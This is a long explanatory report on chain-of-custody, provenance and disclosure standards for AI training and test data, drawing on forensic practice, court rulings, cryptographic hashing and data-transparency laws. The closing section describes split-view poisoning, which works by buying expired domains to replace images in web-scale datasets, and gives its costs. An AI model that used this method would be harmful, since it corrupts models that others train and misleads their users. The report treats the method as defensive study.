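# Chain of custody standards for AI training and evaluation data

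## What a chain of custody is and what it would have to prove about data

A chain of custody is a dated record of every holder, transfer and alteration of an item, which the holders keep so that others can check it. Prosecutors rely on one when they show a jury physical evidence, such as a knife or a bag of powder. Anti-doping laboratories keep one for athletes' samples, and food and timber companies keep looser versions to support claims about where their goods came from. Each person, organisation or system in the record is a custodian, responsible for the item during a stated period. Provenance, a related term, means where an item came from and how it was derived, while custody also covers who was responsible for it at each moment.

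AI developers have a comparable problem with data. They train a model on a very large collection of text, images or other material, then test it on separate questions that should not have appeared in that collection. People outside the company rarely see the training data, so a regulator, a customer or a novelist who suspects that her books are in it mostly has to take the developer's word.

Three faults in training data are worth checking for. Poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or answers, or close copies of them, so a good score may reflect memory. Unlicensed inclusion means using an item without either permission or a legal exception that makes permission unnecessary. Custody records, combined with formal models of provenance and cryptographic proofs, might let an auditor rule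 out some of these faults, and this report examines how far they could do so.

The figures come from an invented dataset, the example corpus, which holds 1,000,000 documents: 700,000 crawled from the web, 200,000 licensed from publishers, 50,000 from users and 50,000 written by another model. The developer keeps a separate test of 500 questions. An attacker might have planted a few hundred pages among the crawled documents. Someone might have posted forty of the test questions on a forum that the crawler visited. A publisher's contract might allow search indexing but have no terms about training.

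### How forensic custody works

Suppose police seize a phone from a robbery suspect. An officer identifies it as possible evidence, notes where and when she found it, and puts it in a numbered bag with a seal that tears if anyone opens it. A technician later opens the bag, copies the phone's memory, and checks that the copy matches the original. He examines only the copy, because switching a phone on can alter its contents. He then reseals the phone and returns it to a locked store. At each handover, the giver and the receiver both sign and record the date and the reason. Before trial, someone checks the seal and the copy again.

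The usual international reference for the digital part of this work is ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), better known by its number, 27037. Its title lists the four processes it covers. Collection here means taking the device away, and acquisition means copying the data from it. The standard also sets four requirements for handling:

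- **Auditability**: an independent assessor can examine what the handlers did.
- **Repeatability**: the same procedure with the same tools gives the same result again.
- **Reproducibility**: the result also holds up with different tools and under different conditions.
- **Justifiability**: the handler can defend the choice of method.

All four apply fairly easily to datasets. If a developer removes duplicates from the example corpus, an auditor who runs the same program on the same input should get the same output.

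An annex to the standard covers the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. In ordinary forensic practice, a transfer record identifies the item, the two parties, the time and place, the purpose, the state of the seal and any changes a handler made. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance but imposes no obligations, and ISO/IEC leave admissibility and weight to national law. They also describe their procedures as essentially reactive, meaning that investigators follow them after an incident. Preparing in advance is called forensic readiness and falls outside the standard. This omission is a problem for AI data because a web page may have changed or vanished by the time anyone complains about it, leaving little to record for a developer who starts then.

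The European Committee for Standardization's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024) comes closer to what a dataset needs. It covers samples from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents as they pass from a reconnaissance team to samplers, carriers and a laboratory. Each handover is a "custody transfer point" with its own digital entry on who now holds the item, and the drafters expect the scheme to suit food chains and retail logistics too. The example corpus has similar handovers, from the crawler's operator to a storage team, then to the engineers who clean the text, then to those who train the model. A datasheet, in which a dataset's makers state its purpose, contents, permitted uses and how it was collected, describes the finished dataset and has no entries for these handovers.

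### What courts accept, and what they leave open

Custody records came out of disputes, and the rules courts have settled on give some idea of how much proof is enough. At the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, prosecutors offered a page from the Wayback Machine, an internet archive that captures websites automatically. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) recounts that the judge would admit the page only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it in person.

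Since December 2017, two additions to the US Federal Rules of Evidence have made it unnecessary in most cases for a witness to come to court to authenticate electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, provided that "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy. Under either rule, a qualified person signs a certificate, the other side gets notice and a chance to object, and if nobody disputes authenticity, no witness has to appear. Digital identification ordinarily means comparing hash values, according to the rule-makers' notes quoted in Above the Law's *Who's Amending the Federal Rules Anyway* (2018). A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes.

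The 2016 article describes a case like the robbery above. One technician copies a phone in San Diego and confirms by hash that the copy is exact, and a second examines the copy in Atlanta. Before the change, both had to testify, but now the first can send a certificate instead.

The certificate does not prove that a record's contents are true. In another of the article's examples, a phone contains a text message stating that Tammy saw Dan shoot a guard. A certificate can establish which phones exchanged the message and when, but Dan can still object that Tammy's account is hearsay. Similarly, a matching hash shows that a crawled page is the one the crawler fetched, even if what the author wrote is false.

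Courts also tolerate some gaps in the chain. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), Justice Antonin Scalia noted that the prosecution need not call everyone who handled an item, and that gaps normally affect the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. A jury can therefore hear about a missing signature and give the evidence less weight. In *United States v. Vitrano*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applies the same rule and adds a presumption of regularity, which means it assumes that police did not tamper with evidence they held unless there is evidence to the contrary. But California's highest court still requires reasonable certainty that nobody altered the item, and this requirement is not met when a "vital link" is missing, according to a passage of *People v. Diaz* (1992) reproduced by the legal-research company Alexi.

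An auditor of AI data could reasonably adopt the tolerance for gaps. If a developer has lost the crawl dates of 3,000 pages out of 700,000, the rest of the record keeps most of its value. The presumption of regularity is harder to adopt, because developers have a commercial interest in high test scores and in not paying for licences, and because the presumption has failed badly even in a government laboratory.

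### The Dookhan case

Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 as a chemist at the Hinton laboratory in Boston, which tested suspected drugs for the police. The laboratory's custody system was fairly well designed. It tracked every sample in both a database and a paper logbook. Chemists could not write to the database, and the evidence officer who released a sample and the chemist who took it both had to initial the logbook.

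That double record exposed Dookhan. On 16 June 2011 an evidence officer was typing in test results when she noticed that the database had no chemist assigned to several of the samples. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) reports that Dookhan had taken ninety samples from the store without signing for them. Her supervisors checked the logbook on 20 June and saw blank lines. By the next day someone had filled them in, dated them 14 June and added the initials of an evidence officer who had not been at work in the meantime. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Hinton Laboratory Drug Lab Internal Inquiry* reports that nobody had copied the page while the lines were blank. It dates the discovery of the new entries a day earlier than the Inspector General does.

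The managers thought this was a lapse in paperwork. Eight months later, the director of the state's laboratory bureau told the local district attorney in a letter that staff had consistently followed the protocols and that nothing suggested any effect on the test results (Han, 2012).

The more serious problem was the test results. State police took over the laboratory in July 2012, and Dookhan soon admitted to "dry labbing" for two or three years. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them and reported results for all. At least a few times, she contaminated a negative sample to make it test positive. She also falsified reports meant to show that the testing machine worked properly. The police usually sent a card with their guess at the drug. According to Distillations, a history-of-science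 magazine, she tested about a fifth of her samples and copied the guess for the rest.

Very little of this could have shown up in a custody record. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General found 196 samples from 2006 to 2012 with no custody documentation, some of them other chemists' samples. Dookhan analysed 6,466 samples in 2010 alone. So for nearly all of her work, the database correctly showed that she had received the sample and that it had gone back to the store, but the account of what she did with it in between depended on her signature.

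There were other warnings. In 2004 she reported 8,391 analyses, while the next most productive chemist of that period averaged 3,640 a year. Colleagues complained, and supervisors concluded that she was rushing. When the database lacked a chemist's name, the head of the evidence office repeatedly blamed a computer glitch and had staff type the name in. Nobody inventoried the evidence safe between 2002 and June 2012.

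Cross-examination did not stop Dookhan either. In *Melendez-Diaz*, which involved drug certificates from the same state laboratory, the Supreme Court held that a defendant may question the analyst who signed a certificate. Dookhan then often testified in court to the identity of substances she had not properly tested. Her monthly output dipped after the ruling but was back up to 617 samples by December 2009.

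A drug chemist told investigators that she might not be able to say which samples she had actually tested, so the court in *Scott* gave every defendant whose certificate she had signed as a chemist a conclusive presumption that misconduct had occurred in the case. Her work had involved more than 40,000 cases. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declined to dismiss them all at once and told prosecutors to drop those they would not or could not retry. The court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) gives the official count as 21,587 dismissals. The American Civil Liberties Union called this the largest single dismissal of convictions in US history, according to the Associated Press' *Court Formally Tosses Over 21,000 Tainted Drug Cases*.

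Dookhan's certificates were attestations, which matter a great deal for AI data. An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a named step on named inputs and obtained named outputs. An example is "We searched the training data for the 500 test questions and removed every match." If that statement is false, an auditor can't detect it from even a perfect log of who held the files. The auditor would have to rerun the search, either in full or on a random sample of documents. In Boston, sampling would have meant retesting some of the powder.

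### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Cryptography can repair some weaknesses of the Hinton logbook. The basic tool is the hash function. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash. Deleting one comma from a document in the example corpus produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Finding a second file with the same hash as a given document should take on the order of 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. So anyone who recorded the hash on the day of collection can later check whether the file is still the same, without having kept a copy.

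A hash does not show who recorded it, but a digital signature identifies the signer. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Dookhan could imitate a colleague's initials with a pen, but she could not have produced that colleague's digital signature without the colleague's private key. She could still have signed false results with her own key. A signature also does not prove when it was made, because the signer can enter any date.

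A developer would normally keep a manifest, a list of every item with its hash, source and licence, but this becomes clumsy at scale. For 1,000,000 documents the hashes alone take up 32 megabytes, and an outsider would want the whole list to check one entry. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that commits to a whole dataset in one number, avoids this. The developer hashes each document to make a leaf, joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any document changes.

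To prove that one document belongs, the developer supplies only the hashes that sit beside its path to the top. Write H for the hash function, d for the document and s₁, s₂ and so on for the neighbouring hashes. The checker computes

h₀ = H(d), h₁ = H(h₀, s₁), h₂ = H(h₁, s₂), …

with each pair in its left-to-right order, and compares the final value with the published root. Every level halves the number of hashes. Nineteen levels can hold 2^19 = 524,288 leaves, which is too few for the example corpus, and twenty can hold 1,048,576. The proof therefore needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in all. For a billion documents it would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The checker sees none of the other documents, which matters to a publisher who has licensed 200,000 of them in confidence. If the developer hashes the whole manifest line together with the text, the root commits it to the stated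 source and licence as well.

If the developer sorts the leaves by hash value before building the tree, it can also prove that a document is absent. It produces the two neighbouring leaves that the document's hash would fall between, with a path for each. This proves only that the exact file is absent. It doesn't rule out near copies, because adding even one space to a test question changes its hash and therefore its place in the order.

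The root also exposes changes to a page that nobody copied. If the laboratory had hashed its logbook every evening and sent the hash to the courthouse, the new entries of 21 June would have changed the logbook's hash, and it would no longer have matched the courthouse's record, which Dookhan could not alter. Similarly, a developer who lodges the root with an outside party before training starts can't later revise the list undetected, though the list could have been false when the root was lodged.

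### Five claims an auditor might want, and a sixth

"The data is clean" combines several claims that need different evidence. A custody record could, at least in principle, support five of them.

| Claim about the example corpus | What an auditor would check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since collection: this document is as it arrived | Its present hash against the hash from the day of collection | Anything that happened to the page before the crawler fetched it |
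| Included: the developer used this document in training | A Merkle path from the document to the root | Whether the training run really read what the record lists |
| Excluded: the developer did not use this document | The two neighbouring leaves in a sorted tree, and a search for near copies | Reworded copies, and data outside the record |
| Complete: the developer used nothing outside the record | Evidence that ties the finished model to the root | Nearly everything, if the auditor has only the record |
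| Lawfully held: the developer had a right to use this document | The licence, consent or legal exception, with its dates and scope | Whether the person who granted the licence owned the rights |

The first claim needs some care because engineers change almost every document before training. They strip menus from web pages, cut long texts and delete duplicates, and every such step gives the text a new hash. The record has to link each new hash to the old one and name the step that produced it, for instance using W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how data was derived.

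Completeness matters more than its place in the list suggests. An exclusion proof shows that a test question is missing from the recorded 1,000,000 documents. If the developer also trained on a folder that it never recorded, the proof is still valid, but the model may have seen the question. A developer therefore needs a complete record to show that a text is absent from the training data, while a novelist needs only one good inclusion proof to show that her book is in it. Forensic custody offers little help, because courts ask about the item presented to them and seldom about items that nobody produced. Cryptographic proofs about the training run itself are an attempt to establish completeness.

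Different faults require proof of different claims. Ruling out contamination requires proof of both exclusion and completeness. Ruling out unlicensed inclusion requires proof of a lawful basis for each item, and also of completeness, because a developer is unlikely to list a pirated library in its own manifest. Proof that a document has not changed since it was collected can detect only poisoning that happens after collection.

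A chain of custody does not address a sixth claim, that the data is harmless. Judging the content takes other methods. A crawled page with a flawless record may still have been written by an attacker, and a licensed medical textbook may be thirty years out of date. Once someone finds a bad document, whoever has to clean up can use the record to find where it came from and what else came from the same place.

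### Who might be cheating

The value of a chain of custody depends on whom the auditor distrusts. An outsider, who has no role in the chain, can edit a web page before it is crawled or break into the storage system afterwards and change the data. A hash taken at collection reveals the later change but not the earlier edit, because it is computed from the already edited page. The record then protects that edited version from alteration.

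A supplier hands over data and makes statements about it. The supplier might be a publisher selling books it has no right to license, a user pasting in test questions, or a contractor labeling a model's output as human writing. If suppliers sign each delivery, none of them can later deny having sent those exact bytes, and the developer knows whom to pursue and which other deliveries to remove. A signature doesn't prove that the supplier's statements are true, so protection against false ones comes mostly from contracts, spot checks and suppliers' fear of being traced.

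The developer is the hardest case because it holds the signing keys, writes the manifest and runs the computers. It is in Dookhan's position, except that no evidence officers keep a second record that it cannot write to. Storing the root elsewhere prevents later revision, and signatures from suppliers let an auditor compare what they sent with what the developer recorded. Neither measure reveals data that the developer gathered itself and left out of the record. If it trains on the 1,000,000 documents in the record and on 60,000 more that it never entered, every hash, signature and Merkle path will still be valid.

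## What datasheets and training-data disclosures record today

Outsiders almost never receive a manifest of a training set, let alone a Merkle root stored elsewhere before training began. They get written descriptions instead. The makers of a public dataset may have written a datasheet or filled in a form on the website that hosts it. The law may require a company that trains a commercial model on private data to post a summary. These documents are only as reliable as their writers are honest, much like the certificates of the Hinton laboratory, but they also hold information that a hash cannot.

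### The seven sections of a datasheet

In the electronics industry, even a capacitor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating limits, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The datasheet's questions fall into seven sections, which follow a dataset from the decision to create it to its maintenance. The table gives the main questions with a short invented entry for the example corpus.

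| Section | What the makers describe | Entry for the example corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom, and who paid | We built the corpus with our own money to train a general-purpose text model. |
| Composition | What the items are, how many there are, known errors, sensitive or confidential content | 1,000,000 documents: 700,000 crawled web pages, 200,000 licensed from publishers, 50,000 from users, 50,000 by another model. About nine in ten are in English. |
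| Collection process | How and when they collected it, who did the work and for what pay, whether the people in the data knew and consented | Our crawler ran from March to August 2026. Users agreed to training in their account settings and can withdraw. |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed, whether they kept the raw data, whether others can get the software | We stripped menus, deleted duplicates and removed every document that matched one of our 500 test questions. We kept the raw pages. |
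| Uses | Past uses, other possible uses, and uses to avoid | Do not use for medical advice. Some of the licensed textbooks are thirty years old. |
| Distribution | Who will receive it, under what licence, and what restrictions third parties impose | We do not share the corpus. Our contracts with publishers forbid it. |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and what happens to corrections and older versions | Our data team answers queries and keeps each version for two years. |

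An outsider can check very little of this. The entry has no hashes, so nobody can tell whether a document has changed since the developer collected it. A novelist learns that publishers licensed 200,000 documents, but not whether her book is one of them. The statement about removing test questions is an attestation, so it supports an exclusion claim only as far as the reader trusts its author. The four sources add up to 1,000,000, but this doesn't show that the entry is complete, because the sum would be the same if the developer had left data out.

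Of the five claims, an outsider could partly check only lawful possession, and only if this entry were more detailed. If the developer named the publishers, the novelist could ask hers whether it had sold such a licence.

Judges also face the completeness problem. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues, from a span of seventeen years, as training material. In September 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta's lawyers that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A judge can find a list implausible and still not know what is missing from it.

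Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend datasheets for data provenance or version tracking, or as verification or proof of what a dataset contains. It would therefore be unfair to criticize datasheets for not serving these purposes.

The form also has a gap around licences, because its final version has a question about copyright restrictions that third parties have imposed but none about whether the makers had a right to use each item. An early version had a section on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large US technology companies and found that teams were likely to avoid that section, so they spread its questions over the others. After advice from lawyers, they also removed direct questions about compliance with regulations.

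### Data statements, data cards and Croissant

Several related formats exist alongside datasheets. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, from 2018, are for language data and give more weight to details about the people behind it, such as the native language or social background of those who labelled the text. Google's data cards are lighter. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has boxes where the dataset's makers select a purpose, such as research or production, and summarise suitable and known unsuitable uses.

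All three are mainly for people to read, as *Croissant* (2024) points out. Croissant is a metadata format that programs can read to find a dataset, load it and compare it with others. MLCommons, the industry consortium that maintains it, has recently moved it much closer to a custody record.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), version 1.1, requires every dataset to have a name, a description, a web address, a licence, a creator, a publication date and a list of its files. Each file may have a SHA-256 hash, which MLCommons strongly recommends for datasets with version numbers but does not require. For files that will still change, such as this year's share prices, it advises leaving the hash out until the file is final. Dataset creators can also state conditions of use, such as "non-commercial only", in a form that software can check.

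Version 1.1 recommends W3C PROV for describing where data came from. One example in the specification describes a file produced by a web crawl. The entry names the crawl, gives the minute it ended, and attributes the file to the Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit that archives the web. Dataset makers can attach such entries to a whole dataset, a file, a column or even a single label, so each label on an image can point to the person who wrote it. On this basis, MLCommons (2026) announced that the new version makes chain-of-custody checks possible.

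That is true of the format if somebody fills it in truthfully. The examples in the specification show who produced a file and from what. None records a handover that both the giver and the receiver confirm, which is the core of a forensic record. The dataset's publisher writes both the hashes and the provenance entries, and can rewrite them later undetected unless someone else has kept a copy. The hashes also cover whole files rather than single documents. If the developer packs its 700,000 crawled pages into seven archives, there are only seven hashes, and using one to prove that a page was included means handing over the whole archive.

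Even the hashes need checking. The first example in the specification has two values labelled as SHA-256 that are 32 characters long, but a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64. The values may have been shortened for display or produced by an older hash function, but either way, a program that checked the real files against them would report an error.

### How much of it people fill in

Most datasets on public sites have little documentation, though popular ones usually have more. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets hosted on 16 March 2023 by Hugging Face, one of the largest such sites. Hugging Face offers a template for a "dataset card", a page with five main sections that resemble a datasheet's. Only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with anything on it, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

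More popular datasets also tended to have more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets that had cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Yang and colleagues searched for the section titles and checked for text beneath them, so these figures don't measure whether the text was accurate. In the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

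A smaller study used finer questions and got a worse result. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, took the 25 most popular datasets from each of four sites and looked for some forty pieces of information on the page where users download the data. They first published the work in 2023. The makers had nearly always described earlier uses of the data, but much less often how they had cleaned it or when they had collected it:

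| Information on the download page | All 100 datasets | The 25 on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already served | 95% | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% | 32% |
| When the makers collected the data | 19% | 4% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% | 0% |

The 4% is a single dataset. Missing collection dates and older versions are especially serious gaps in a custody record. An auditor needs the collection date to know which version of a web page the crawler saw, and the older versions to know which one a given model learned from.

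Rondina and colleagues also noticed that the design of the site mattered a great deal. On OpenML and the University of California, Irvine repository, whose forms include a licence field, all 50 datasets listed a licence. So a required field does get filled in, but the entry can still be wrong, as the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of licence labels showed.

Hugging Face has since grown more than twentyfold. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, collected metadata for 554,300 of its datasets on 1 December 2025. Their creators had declared a language for 10.2% and a task for 12.9%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on the site and found that only 7.1% listed any training dataset in their metadata, which makes it hard to trace most models to their data.

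Researchers who publish a dataset with a paper are more thorough. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made Croissant's "responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as collection, labelling and bias, compulsory for dataset papers. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 dataset papers and found information for 64% of Croissant's 30 fields on average. The figure is approximate because a language model read 500 of those papers without a human check. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection, which was also the weak point on Hugging Face.

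Arda and colleagues want to save authors work by having a model draft the metadata from the paper. The best systems in their test were unreliable on fields that need long answers. Better models will presumably improve on these fields, but they can't supply a collection date that nobody recorded. MLCommons reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, but this is weak evidence that their custody is documented, because hosting sites can generate the technical fields automatically from the files.

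Provenance records can be poor even for medical data, although governments regulate medicine closely. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, scored four well-known collections of scans and gave them an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three of the four did not record who had made each annotation, when, or with what tool. The scoring scheme belongs to the proposed standard, so low marks are to be expected, but the missing information is what a custody record consists of. *VIDS* attributes the gaps to the lack of any standard that required this information.

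### What the law requires developers to publish

Large AI companies train mostly on data that outsiders cannot download. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before making a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians. The requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones.

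The statute lists twelve items, and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current wording. The developer must describe:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, how many data points they contain (a range will do) and of what types
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
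- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other modification and its purpose, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and any use of synthetic data

Systems that serve only security or the operation of aircraft are exempt, and so are military systems that only federal bodies can use.

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines "train" more broadly than usual, to include testing, validating and fine-tuning a system. The developer of the example corpus would therefore have to cover its 500 test questions as well as its 1,000,000 documents, but would not have to state whether the two overlap.

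Most of the uncertainty comes from the statute's requirement of a "high-level summary", because it does not define "high-level", as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes. According to an article from the law firm ECJ, an earlier draft of the bill required a description of each dataset, and legislators softened it partly because a developer's choice of datasets may itself be a trade secret. The statute also sets no penalty of its own and, unlike laws that require outside audits of large developers, does not assign anyone to check a summary against the data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, expects the state to act through its general unfair competition law.

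Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. In the Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top tenth of the web domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer. A novelist could learn from this list that the crawler took a great deal from a particular site, but not which pages it took.

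Article 10 of the same Act sets quality rules for the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must record where the data came from, how they collected, labelled and cleaned it, and what assumptions they made, and they must examine it for bias. The Act's annex on technical documentation uses the word "datasheets". Providers give this documentation to regulators on request, and it is not public. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

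Japan's Principles Code of August 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that publishes nothing does not break the law by ignoring it.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 illustrates how general a "high-level" disclosure can be. It groups the data into broad sources, which Popular AI lists as public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018.

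OpenAI's disclosure covers the statute's requirement on synthetic data but addresses the period of collection only loosely. Whether it meets the "sources or owners" requirement is harder to judge. A category such as "partnerships" doesn't name a source in the everyday sense, though the statute may not require more. OpenAI also doesn't separate its systems, although the duty applies anew to each release, so a reader can't tell which model was trained on which data. A lawyer writing for ECJ says a single collective summary of all datasets is arguably contrary to both the purpose and the text of the law. No court has yet ruled on that.

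*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's summary more harshly, because it does not tell copyright holders whether their property is in the data or state explicitly whether the data includes private information. The privacy complaint concerns an item on California's list of required disclosures. The copyright complaint goes beyond the law, which only requires a developer to state whether the datasets include any protected material, and for a web crawl the answer is bound to be yes. An illustrator who reads the summary can work out little more than that the crawler was running when she posted her drawings.

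The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies on how much they publish. In December 2025, Orr reports, the researchers found that the make-up of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are. AB 2013 took effect a few weeks later, so the finding doesn't show whether the law has helped.

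### The trade-secret objection

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. In its motion to block enforcement, xAI claimed that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026).

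Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely. He also found xAI's evidence thin and criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so it will not settle the constitutional questions.

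The trade-secret objection to disclosure has some substance. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, and a company that has found an unusually good supply of engineering manuals, for example, would have reason to keep it secret. Gebru and colleagues warned in their original proposal that a datasheet might inadvertently reveal proprietary information. California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. A summary that general seems unlikely to help either competitors or copyright holders.

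AI researchers who support California told the court that undisclosed training data can conceal contaminated benchmarks and copyrighted material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right about the danger, but somebody would have to search the data to learn that forty of the 500 test questions were on a forum that the crawler visited, because even an honest summary covering all twelve items would not reveal it.

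A cryptographic record could ease part of this conflict. The developer could file a Merkle root, which would reveal nothing useful to rivals, and later disclose individual entries to a court or an auditor. The summary would still be needed, because California defends its law partly as a way for people to compare systems and judge where the systems' biases might come from, and a 32-byte hash would not help them do either.

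### What datasheets hold that hashes do not

Suppose the users who supplied 50,000 of the documents in the example corpus had agreed to let the developer use them only to fix bugs. The documents would have the same hashes as if the users had agreed to training. A datasheet includes questions about what the people in the data agreed to, how the makers asked them, and whether they can change their minds. It also covers the dataset's purpose and known biases, which hashes also don't record. A manifest with a language field could show that nine in ten documents are in English, but a person who understands the risk has to write the warning against using old textbooks for medical advice.

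When a table has gaps, an engineer may delete the incomplete rows or fill each gap with the most common value in its column. A formal provenance record can show that she filled the gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the datasheet to explain why she chose that value, why she did not delete the rows, and what the filled cells now mean. Without a datasheet, the next user has to reconstruct her reasoning from the record of steps. The book says registries should require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit.

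Datasheets can also change the data, at least in principle. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers for the same reason. A crawler that hashes pages as they arrive, for example, does not prompt anyone to reconsider those plans. Some of the answers also help with security, since they cover who collected the data and who maintains it. But *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that the questions on maintenance and support do not specifically address the dataset's security.

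Orr doubts that such documentation records decisions faithfully. He argues that the public learns little from a list of a dataset's contents without the reasons for including them. For example, we do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover new pages or which ones they fetch first. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr says people build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers never learn that other choices were possible and have nothing to contest.

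The studies of dataset cards partly support his criticism, because the sections on collection and processing are among the emptiest. A datasheet written during the work, as Gebru and colleagues intended, would avoid some of it, but a reader can't tell when a datasheet was written. Dated custody entries would help, since an engineer who logs each step as she takes it is less able to tidy up her account later. If she drops 12,000 forum pages from the example corpus in June, the log will record the date, the program and the pages, but it will include her view that the forum was mostly spam, or a colleague's disagreement, only if it has a field for reasons and somebody insists that she fill it in.

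## Fixing the data at the moment of collection

A web page can change an hour after a crawler reads it, so the best time to record what the crawler received is when the page arrives. Two attacks published in 2023 exploit data collections that have no such record, or where an attacker can predict when the record will be made.

### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Many large image datasets are indexes of web addresses, with a caption for each image. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from those addresses. Dataset makers leave out the images themselves because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. LAION-5B, an index of five billion images, would take up several hundred terabytes if it included them.

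Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe an attack on such indexes that they call split-view poisoning, because the maker and a later user see different content at the same address. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses, while the captions in the index stay the same. The maker recorded each image's location but not the image itself, so the only custodian between listing and download was whoever owned the domain.

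The attack is cheap. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets, according to the paper's text (its table has somewhat lower figures). COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

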